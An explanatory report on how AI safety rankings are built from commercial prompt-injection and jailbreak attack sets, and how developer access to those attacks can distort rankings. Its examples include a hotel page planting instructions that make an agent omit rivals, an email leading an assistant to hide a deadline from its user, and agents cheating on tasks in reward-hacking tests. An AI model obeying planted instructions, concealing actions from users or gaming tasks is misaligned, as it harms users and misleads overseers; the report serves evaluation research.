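# AI safety rankings built on commercial attack sets

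## Attack sets, success rates and safety rankings

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests and to follow the instructions of the people using them. Both kinds of training sometimes fail. To produce a safety ranking, an evaluator runs attacks against each model, counts how often they succeed, and publishes the models in order of success rate.

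Outside rankings supply safety results that developers often haven't published. For *HELM Safety*, a Stanford University project, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for published results on five public safety tests. Most of the models they checked had none on most of the tests, so they ran all five on 24 models themselves. Companies and government bodies now run similar comparisons using attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends such comparisons to inform people choosing a model.

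A *jailbreak* is a user's prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot never to give out the recipe for its ginger biscuits. A customer asks for the recipe, and the chatbot refuses. The customer then asks for a short play in which an old baker teaches the recipe to an apprentice. If the play contains the recipe, the second prompt is a jailbreak.

*Indirect prompt injection* comes from someone other than the user. For example, a traveller asks an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser or a mailbox, to compare five hotels. The owner of one hotel has hidden an instruction in its web page for AI agents to leave out the other four. The agent follows the instruction and recommends that hotel, and the traveller sees nothing odd. The owner doesn't need to target a particular person, because the same instruction can work on every agent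 that opens the page.

*Red teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. For example, the bakery could pay someone to spend a week trying to extract the recipe from the chatbot before customers can use it.

### What an attack set contains

An attack set is a collection of prompts or planted texts written to make a model break its rules. To serve as a test, each text also needs a goal, a scenario, and a rule for judging whether the attack worked.

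*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models. Each of the 41 scenarios specifies a harmless task from a user, a place where an attacker could plant text, a harmful action for the attacker to aim at, and criteria for success. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of its summary. Other scenarios involve coding agents and agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard.

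Sets of jailbreaks have the same parts in a simpler form. The goal is a request the model should refuse, the attack text is a reworked version of that request, and the scenario may be just a chat window.

An evaluator can use such a set in a *static test*, which replays a fixed list of attacks against every model. An *adaptive attacker* is a person or program that changes its attacks according to how the model behaves. The Gray Swan competition had both. Its 464 participants could see a model's response, revise their text and try again. Afterwards the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, unchanged, against all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last by a wide margin in the live competition, where 8.5% of attempts against it worked. In the replay, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, so Gemini did better than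 two other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate both times.

### What the success rate counts

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that work, so lower is better for the model. The rate depends on what counts as an attack. For one competition, Dziemian and colleagues counted every exchange between a participant and a model, including exploratory ones that the participant never submitted for judging. That gives 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8%.

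Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates go wrong in what they compare or how they measure it. They treat a success rate as an estimate, just as survival in a drug trial is an estimate of survival in a wider group of patients. Comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another wouldn't show which drug works better, however large the trials. They argue that two success rates should be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity, and tight error bars don't guarantee either condition.

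### Repeated tries

Attackers can often try more than once, so evaluators also report *success within k attempts*: the chance that at least one of k tries at the same goal works. If each try works with probability p, and the tries are independent, the formula is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an attack succeeds on 0.5% of tries, a single try fails with probability 0.995, and fifteen in a row fail with probability 0.995^15, or about 0.928. The chance of at least one success in fifteen tries is therefore about 7.2%.

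The system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections across 28 scenarios. Against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time on one try and 5.5% of the time within 15 tries. The second figure is lower than the 7.2% expected if every try had an independent 0.5% chance of success. Rounding does not explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.45% per try would still give 6.5%.

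The formula fails because the tries are not independent. Tries at the same goal share a scenario, and some scenarios are much harder to break than others. After ten failures, the scenario is probably a hard one, so the eleventh try will probably fail too. If nine of ten scenarios never break and the tenth breaks on 5% of tries, the average rate per try is 0.5%. The tenth scenario has a 54% chance of breaking within 15 tries, so the average over all ten is 5.4%. This is close to the figure for Opus 4.8, but many other mixtures would also produce a similar figure.

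Success within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over scenarios, each with its own chance p of success per attempt. When p differs between scenarios and k is above one, this average is lower than the value calculated from the average p, and the gap can be very large. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models repeated jailbreak attempts with a similar average over prompts of very unequal difficulty. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 tries on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives results for up to 200 tries against Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface.

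| Model | One try | Tries | If tries were independent | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |

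The one-try rate therefore does not determine the rate after many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw why when they ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. The average one-try success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success rates across prompts changed a great deal.

### Three choices that change a ranking

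An evaluator can change how models rank on safety just by changing the number of tries an attacker gets. Suppose attacks on model A work 1% of the time in every scenario, while attacks on model B never work in nine scenarios out of ten but work 20% of the time in the tenth. With one try per scenario, the average success rate is 1% for A and 2% for B, so A ranks higher. With 15 tries, the chance that at least one works averages 14% for A and 9.6% for B, so B ranks higher.

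Which setup looks safer can depend on how successful attacks are counted. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 14 scenarios with an agent that operates a screen, giving an automated attacker 200 tries at each. When the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, 7.14% of tries succeeded, and 7 scenarios had at least one successful attack. Without the reasoning, fewer tries succeeded (6.21%), but 9 scenarios had at least one successful attack. With only 14 scenarios, the difference could be due to chance.

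Allowing more attempts can also narrow the gap between models. In the Gray Swan competition, the attack success rate per attempt was 17 times higher against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against Claude Opus 4.5. But the gap was less than threefold in the number of scenarios broken at least once, with all 37 scored scenarios broken for Gemini and 13 for Claude. Which count is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone who plants one text in a public page may get only one try at each agent that reads it, while someone with a fixed target can keep trying, at a growing risk of detection.

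The judge, which decides whether an attack has worked, also matters. It can be a person, a program that looks for a certain action or phrase, or another language model. Dziemian and colleagues used two judges for most scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. The reply had to score above 7 out of 10. The organisers based this threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

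That second requirement, concealment, affects models unequally. Among the more robust models, which carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, between 24% and 46% of those cases also passed the language-model judge. For example, a hypothetical model that carries out the action in 2% of attempts and hides it in 24% of those cases would rank as less safe than one with rates of 1.5% and 46% if only the action counted. If concealment were also required, the first model would rank as safer, with an attack success rate of 0.48% against 0.69%. Both rules are defensible, because a user might care most about the action itself or about actions that nobody will notice.

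Product safeguards, the extra programs that a developer runs around a model, can also change a ranking. Some are guard models, which screen prompts or answers for harmful content. Others, which Anthropic calls probes, inspect incoming material for planted instructions before the main model acts on it. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic published results from a stronger automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios. Without the probes, 19.47% of its attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. The probes lowered those rates to 15.76% and 12.80%, which reversed the order of the two models.

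Even with the probes off, another safeguard, a filter for hacking requests, diverted about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although the filter may have made those requests unrepresentative. The 56.87% figure fairly describes what a customer would have encountered with the probes off, but it doesn't measure Fable 5.1 on its own.

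Comparisons between developers have the same problem, and less information is available about them. For the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off any filters that ran by default. For its July comparison, Anthropic had the Claude models tested without additional safeguards and its rivals' models tested through their public services, which may include safeguards. If this difference skewed the results, it probably put Claude at a disadvantage.

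### From collection to ranking

All these choices can be disclosed and argued over. A further problem lies in where the attacks go between one test and the next.

Gray Swan collected attacks through a competition with a $40,000 prize pool, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. Participants in such a competition tailor their attacks to the models they are given, which biases a later benchmark against those models. Anthropic noted that models that took part typically do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that did not, and it has stopped reporting results for those that did.

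The collector then shares or sells the attacks. After the competition, each participating developer received the complete attack data on its own models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. CAISI and its British counterpart received all the data. The public received 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen and on no closed model. The stated purpose of sharing was to support research on robustness. An obvious use of such data is to train a model or a filter to resist the attacks, which is also what a customer would want the developer to do.

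Finally, the collector, or someone using its material, ranks the models. Dziemian and colleagues ranked 13 models in their paper, kept most of the attack texts private, and offered to run the full benchmark on request. The benchmark in the Opus 5 system card builds on that competition with new scenarios, so models were not simply ranked on the attacks their developers had already received. But both sets of attacks came from the same firm and the same kind of contest, and successful attacks can be very similar. In the original competition, near-copies of a single text worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

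The result then reaches people who never see the attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reprinted the figures that put Opus 5 ahead of its rivals. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who writes the blog, added that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it "in specific cases".

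A developer's *exposure* is the share of a test's attacks that it has seen, or has close copies of, before the test. A model can score well whether its developer's exposure is high or low. Anthropic reported that its models had saturated most public prompt-injection benchmarks, meaning that they scored too well for the tests to separate them, and it retired one benchmark for that reason. Models would produce such scores whether they had become harder to attack by any method or only by the methods in the test. Once developers can train on the attacks used to rank their models, or on close relatives of those attacks, it is unclear what a model's rank measures.

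## Who sells attack sets and who ranks models with them

A developer's exposure depends on who collects the attacks and what else they do with them. Gray Swan collects attacks, supplies them to developers and ranks those developers' models. F5, a network security company, ranks models with the red-teaming product it sells to businesses. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models on ability, speed and price, builds its safety ranking mainly from public tests.

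### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan gets its attacks from the Arena, a website where people compete for prize money by trying to make AI models break their rules. It opened in September 2024. By early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 challenges, 147 tested models and more than $1 million in prizes.

Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025. It counted 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models, and 62,000 of those attempts worked. The prizes came to $171,800 (Gray Swan, 2025). In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) describes an October 2026 contest that offered $300,000 for prompt injections alone. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it.

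Finding attacks has become harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest open Chinese models were often broken within minutes, and that clever contestants could usually break even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contestants now attack agents in realistic software environments, and Fredrikson says fewer people are able and willing to do this. The Arena's chat community still has about 15,000 members, but far fewer people find the attacks.

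Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers. There, vetted contestants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual guardrails.

Lakera, another security firm, similarly distilled its b3 benchmark from people's attempts to beat its game Gandalf: Agent Breaker, according to Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk*. Snyk, which evaluates models itself, objects that b3 grades only the agent's next action and so misses harmful actions that come a few steps later. Gray Swan's 2026 competition avoided part of this problem by letting the agent take several actions before the judges scored it.

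### The 2026 competition

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 ran for three weeks. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 gave the agent tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, 15 had it work on code, and 8 had it operate a screen. Four of the 41 formed a pilot round, which Gray Swan left out of the final scores.

Contestants had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They could read the conversation up to the point where the agent read their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single planted text. They did not test attacks that build up over several exchanges.

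Gray Swan also hid the models' names behind random labels, different for each contestant, to keep a model's reputation from attracting or deterring attackers. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. But the 50 most active of the 464 contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the ranking largely reflects what those 50 people thought of trying.

Attacks succeeded less often against the larger Claude models, at rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But across all the models, the correlation between ability and attack success was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods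 matter more than a model's general ability. If they are right, a developer can move up the ranking by changing its training, without building a more capable model.

Three of the 13 models cannot read images, so their scores cover 29 scenarios instead of 37, leaving out those in which a model operates a screen. This probably affected some of the gaps in the ranking. Attacks on Gemini worked 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it used other tools. Without the screen scenarios, Gemini would still have come last, but by a much smaller margin.

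The models also ran with different reasoning settings. Gray Swan switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models, to be fair to those that have none, but it stayed on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Only Kimi later ran both ways. When Gray Swan replayed successful attacks on it, they worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. If reasoning also helps other models resist attacks, leaving it on favoured Gemini, which still ranked last.

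### Turning successful attacks into a benchmark

Gray Swan then built a reusable benchmark from the 8,648 successful attacks, sampling up to nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario. The benchmark contains 2,679 attacks, fewer than the 4,797 possible with 13 models and 41 scenarios, because many pairings had fewer than nine successes and some had none.

The models that were easiest to break account for the most attacks. There are 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 315 against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, and only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5. The cap of nine reduced this imbalance. Attacks on Gemini made up about a fifth of all successes in the competition but only about an eighth of the benchmark.

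Choosing attacks this way produces the bias against participating models that Anthropic noted. The effect can be large for a model that few attacks break. In the replay, 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks worked on Opus 4.5, or about 67. The set included 44 attacks that had already beaten Opus. At least half of the attacks from Claude models worked again on the model they came from, so those 44 produced at least 22 of the 67 successes. Without them, the attack success rate against Opus would have been at most about 1.7%.

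The effect matters less for a model that many attacks break. Gray Swan added Gemini 3 Pro to the replay, and 16% of the attacks worked on it, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 attacks taken from Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on that model again, removing them would still leave its rate at about 37%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resisted these attacks much better, although no contestant had yet had a chance to adapt an attack to it.

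The mix of source models also affects how well the benchmark separates the strongest models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. A benchmark made mostly of attacks that broke weak models therefore gives the strongest models very low attack success rates, which makes them hard to tell apart.

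An evaluator could exclude from each model's score the attacks developed against that model. That would remove only part of the bias, because contestants reused ideas across models, and models from the same developer may share weaknesses. Attacks developed against Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus more than 10% of the time, while those developed against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 worked 1% to 5% of the time. Sonnet and Opus may share weaknesses, or the attacks that beat Sonnet may be stronger because it was hard to break.

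Collecting attacks only on models outside the ranking would make the ranking fairer. But only a model that is hard to break yields attacks that challenge the top-ranked models, and people will usually want such a model in the ranking.

The benchmark's composition also gives a rough estimate of how many of its attacks each developer would have seen. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, writes that developers receive their share of the attacks "to train defenses", and that a held-out portion keeps the benchmark sound. That share covers attacks on a developer's own models and on open-weight ones, so Anthropic would have received 1,294 of the 2,679 attacks, or 48%, and OpenAI 46%. Counting near-copies of attacks on other companies' models would raise both figures. The attacks were shared after the competition, so the concern applies to later models tested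 on the same benchmark.

### What Gray Swan sells to developers

Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises several services built on the Arena. One is an automated attacker, a language model trained on Arena attack strategies and adapted to the customer's rules. In another, the Arena's best performers do private red teaming, and the customer receives transcripts, severity judgments and raw data on the attempts. Gray Swan also runs its benchmarks for customers and offers safety training for open-weight models.

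Customers can use these services to measure a model and to improve it. Gray Swan offers to compare a developer's successive training versions, its safeguard settings and its competitors' models. It also recommends using a continuous supply of attack findings to design filters and in the later stages of training. A developer could therefore learn before release how a model compares with its rivals, and keep working on it if it compares badly. This is a sensible way to make a product safer, but it means a published score may follow many rounds of testing by the same firm.

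Gray Swan says its results are suitable for model cards, the documents developers publish with a model release, and that developers cite it more than any other outside red-teaming firm. Anthropic has used its tests repeatedly. The Decoder reported that in the comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, attacks on rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time.

In these cases the ranking appears in a system card, which one of the ranked companies writes. Readers get detailed results they might otherwise never see, but the company decides which results to include. A system card is therefore weaker evidence about the whole field than a table in which the evaluator reports every model it tested.

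### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a table that ranks AI models on safety, on December 1, 2026. In its first week, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan says its researchers write the benchmarks, test newly released models on them and publish every result.

Not all 17 benchmarks use attacks. The one for reward hacking measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nobody tries to trick the agent in these tests, so a developer cannot prepare for them by blocking known attacks, although it could train on similar tasks.

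Two of the attack-based benchmarks test safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Each tests 54 models with jailbreaks, some in a single message and some spread over a conversation. The main figure is the chance that an attack works in one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra it was 1.4% on the chemical benchmark and 2.9% on the biological one, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

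Faisal reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared 15 models under single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. When attackers could use a whole conversation, their success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Changing the proportion of single messages to conversations in a benchmark that combines them can therefore change how it ranks models.

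The tracker also has a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, where models rank quite differently than they do on reward hacking. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. Attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. The tracker doesn't identify a single safest model, because a model's rank depends heavily on the benchmark.

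Small differences in rank may also be due to chance. On the reward-hacking benchmark, which has 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, which is wide enough that it could include the rates of several neighbouring models.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. But it draws its attacks from the Arena competitions, and developers receive data from at least some of those competitions, so they may still have trained on similar attacks.

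The tracker shows results from the competitions themselves as well as the benchmarks. In a challenge that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, attacks worked on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of 24 models, and on 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It is harder to prepare a model for a live competition than for a replay, because contestants can change an attack that the model has learned to resist. Live results also vary more with who takes part.

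### F5's CASI and ARS

F5 entered this business by buying CalypsoAI, an AI security company founded in 2018. F5's research arm, F5 Labs, publishes monthly tables of the ten leading models on two measures. The Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) covers common jailbreaks and prompt injections against a model. The Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) covers longer attacks on a system built around the model. A higher score is better on both measures, unlike on an attack success rate.

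The attacks for CASI come from a library that CalypsoAI built. F5 says the library grows by more than 10,000 prompts a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many prompts go into a model's monthly score or how different they are from older ones. The difference matters because ten thousand rewordings of one trick would test much less than a hundred separate tricks.

F5 designed CASI because it considers a plain attack success rate misleading. Suppose 5% of attacks work on each of two models, but simple requests succeed against the first while only elaborate attacks that need a lot of computing power succeed against the second. F5 wants the second model to score higher. CASI therefore takes account of an attack's complexity and impact and of the model's "defensive breaking point", meaning the easiest successful attack route and the least computing power it requires. This is reasonable to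 measure, since attackers tend to choose the easiest method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly ranks safeguards by what it costs to break them. However, F5's description gives no formula for combining the elements of CASI, so an outsider cannot check how much each one counts.

For ARS, F5 uses groups of autonomous attack agents that adapt as they go. They try to extract private data, work out how the system is built and compromise its infrastructure. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how sophisticated an attacker must be to succeed, how long the system holds out, and whether failed attacks reveal useful information, such as what kind of filter blocked them.

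CASI and ARS can produce very different rankings. In F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), the August CASI table has Claude Fable 5 first with 98.01, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 97.62 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 97.40. The August ARS table has OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini first with 92.33, and neither Fable 5 nor Sonnet 5 is among the ten models listed. Sonnet 5 had led July's ARS table with 98.26. The August table doesn't show whether its score fell below 83.09, the lowest of the ten, or F5 left it out.

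A model can have a high ARS but very low ability. Microsoft's Phi-4 came seventh in August with an ARS of 86.14, but averaged only 4.9% on the capability tests that F5 lists. Phi-4 may have strong defences, but it may also be too weak to carry out the harmful steps an attacker wants, which would make it safe in a way that is of little use to a customer.

F5 updates the tables monthly, but it doesn't seem to repeat every test each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ARS of 94.57 in every table from November 2025 to June 2026, and Phi-4 had 87.34 in nine tables in a row. Adaptive attackers would be very unlikely to produce the same score to two decimal places every month, so F5 was probably carrying old results forward. Both models' CASI scores changed over the same period, in some months by several points. A reader who compares the ARS of a new model with that of an old one may therefore be comparing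 tests from different months, run with different versions of the attack agents.

F5 sells the technology behind the scores as F5 AI Red Team. The company says it can apply the same red teaming to a customer's own AI systems, and it chooses models for the leaderboards partly by what its customers use. It markets mainly to businesses that choose and deploy models, whereas Gray Swan also sells directly to the companies that train them. The risk that developers will see the attacks through a sale is therefore more obvious with Gray Swan. However, F5 Labs publishes explanations of some attacks, which any developer can read. Its October 2025 notes described a jailbreak, newly added to the leaderboard test, that disguises forbidden words as puzzles.

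### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines versions of four public tests, FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, with one the firm developed itself. That test checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when a user applies common jailbreak techniques.

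The index combines a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its answer rate on harmless requests about the same subjects. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight because the harms are severe.

The weight given to refusing harmful requests can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 86% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 94%. With equal weights, B ranks higher, with 93 to A's 92. If refusing harmful requests counts for two-thirds of the score, A ranks higher, with 94.0 to B's 92.7. A company that worries more about dangerous answers than annoyed customers would prefer the second weighting, but a company running a medical or security help desk might not.

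The index's first version covers a narrow range of harms. Artificial Analysis chose requests that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical and biological weapons. It left out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment, such as bias, or depends heavily on context, such as privacy. It also postponed coverage of malicious tool calls, which prompt injection often causes. A model could therefore lead the index and still do badly on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

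Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without safety filters. This approximates what a determined person could get from each model, but only the closed models' scores can include the effect of a developer's filters.

Unlike with Gray Swan or F5, developers can prepare for the index's four public tests without a contract or a competition. Artificial Analysis's own test uses common techniques, which developers probably know too. The firm calls the index a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

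Sellers of attacks also had a role in the launch. Artificial Analysis released the index with a list of risks for businesses, developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. The list's supporters included Gray Swan, Cisco and Scale AI.

### The arrangements compared

Gray Swan's Arena feeds several of the rankings below, so their results are not fully independent of one another.

| Ranking | Source of the attacks | What developers or customers can obtain | What is ranked | Where it appears |
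|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's 2026 competition and benchmark | Paid contestants in the Arena | Attacks on a participant's own models and on open-weight models; tests on request | 13 models, by attack success rate | Research paper |
| Gray Swan's tests for developers | Arena attacks and an automated attacker trained on them | Private red teaming, raw attempt data, comparisons with rivals | A developer's models, sometimes with rivals | System cards, including Anthropic's |
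| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Arena attacks, for the benchmarks that use attacks | Published scores; private evaluations for sale | Up to 54 models on the chemical and biological benchmarks | Gray Swan's website |
| CASI | F5's attack library | Red teaming of a customer's own systems | Resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections | F5 Labs' monthly table |
| ARS | F5's autonomous attack agents | Red teaming of a customer's own systems | Resistance of a system built around the model | F5 Labs' monthly table |
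| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Four public tests and one of its own | The public tests | 56 models, by refusals and harmless requests answered | Artificial Analysis' website |

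## The argument that such a ranking can be trained to

The argument that developers' exposure to a test's attacks can put a ranking in the wrong order has five premises:

1. The ranking rests on a limited stock of attacks.
2. Developers can get those attacks or close relatives of them.
3. Developers gain from a better rank.
4. Training on the attacks improves a model's score more than it improves the model's resistance to new attacks.
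5. Developers differ in exposure.

The conclusion is that a less safe model can rank above a safer one. The third premise explains why a developer would train for the ranking, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a developer that trains on the attacks only to protect its customers can distort the ranking just as much.

### How exposure changes a score

A simple formula gives the attack success rate that an evaluator will measure:

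measured rate = e × b + (1 − e) × a

Here e is the developer's exposure, b is the success rate of the exposed attacks after training, and a is the success rate of new attacks.

Suppose the developer of model A has seen 80% of the attacks in a test. After training on them, only 1% of those attacks still work, but 10% of new ones do. Model A's measured attack success rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. The developer of model B has seen none of the attacks, and 6% of them work. Model A ranks as safer, although new attacks would work more often against it.

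The formula can also be written as a − e × (a − b). The part in brackets is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's results on new attacks and on attacks it could have trained on. If the gap is zero, exposure has no effect on the score. In the example the gap is 9 percentage points, so A overtakes B once its developer's exposure passes four ninths, or about 44%.

Now suppose B's developer has also seen 80% of the attacks and cut their success rate to 1%. B's measured rate falls to 2.0%, and B ranks above A again, but the difference between the models shrinks from 4 points to 0.8. In a test of 1,000 independent attacks, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 1.3 points between models with rates this low. An evaluator would need about 2,800 attacks to separate them reliably, compared with about 350 if all the attacks were new.

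Equal exposure also does not restore the order if one developer trains more effectively on the attacks it has seen. If training cuts the success rate of exposed attacks to 0.5% for A but only to 2% for B, A scores 2.4% and B scores 2.8%. The fifth premise could therefore be that developers differ in their exposure to the attacks or in how effectively they train on them.

Outsiders can rarely put real numbers into the formula. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most language models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties can't measure it without access to the training data. A company that sells attacks at least knows which attacks it delivered to whom.

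### Where the premises could fail

The set of attacks behind a ranking can grow. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round. But the number of distinct ideas may grow more slowly than the number of attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts from the first competition by strategy, they found only 27 strategies. They also found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of these each came from a single contestant. A new round therefore weakens the first premise only to the extent that it adds new ideas.

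An evaluator can also keep its attacks secret. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, withheld their exact attacks, partly to stop developers from fitting their models to the test. But they took the techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Developers can read much of that material, so they can train their models against the techniques even though they can't train on the exact attacks.

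A developer's incentive to train for a better rank depends on how much the reward differs between places. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models a ranking as a game in which each developer earns a reward for its place and pays for any training aimed at the test. A developer has no reason to train for the test if the training needed to pass the next model would cost more than the higher place is worth. The incentive is therefore strong where the reward rises sharply, for example at first place, and weak where it changes gradually from place to place.

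Chen and colleagues also prove a result that counts against the conclusion. If developers reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its own training alone, the models rank in order of underlying quality. The proof assumes that a better model's training advantage doesn't shrink as the target score rises, so its developer can always respond to a rival with no more effort. On this account, a stable but wrong order can't occur, and the usual failure is an endless race in which developers keep training to gain or defend a place.

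This result is less reassuring for rankings built on commercial attack sets. In the main model, training for the test takes every developer the same effort, but a developer that receives thousands of relevant attacks after sponsoring a competition needs much less effort than one that has to invent them. If the race never settles, the order may also be wrong on the day a customer looks at it.

The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. A model that trains on many planted instructions might learn a general rule, such as not obeying instructions it finds in material it was only asked to read. Its resistance to new attacks would then improve along with its score, and exposure would hardly matter. Against this, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that recent Gemini models resist over 99% of attacks replayed from Gray Swan's Arena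 but still fall to new attacks from an adaptive attacker. However, that attacker may be stronger than the Arena's contestants, so the result doesn't show how much the novelty of the attacks matters.

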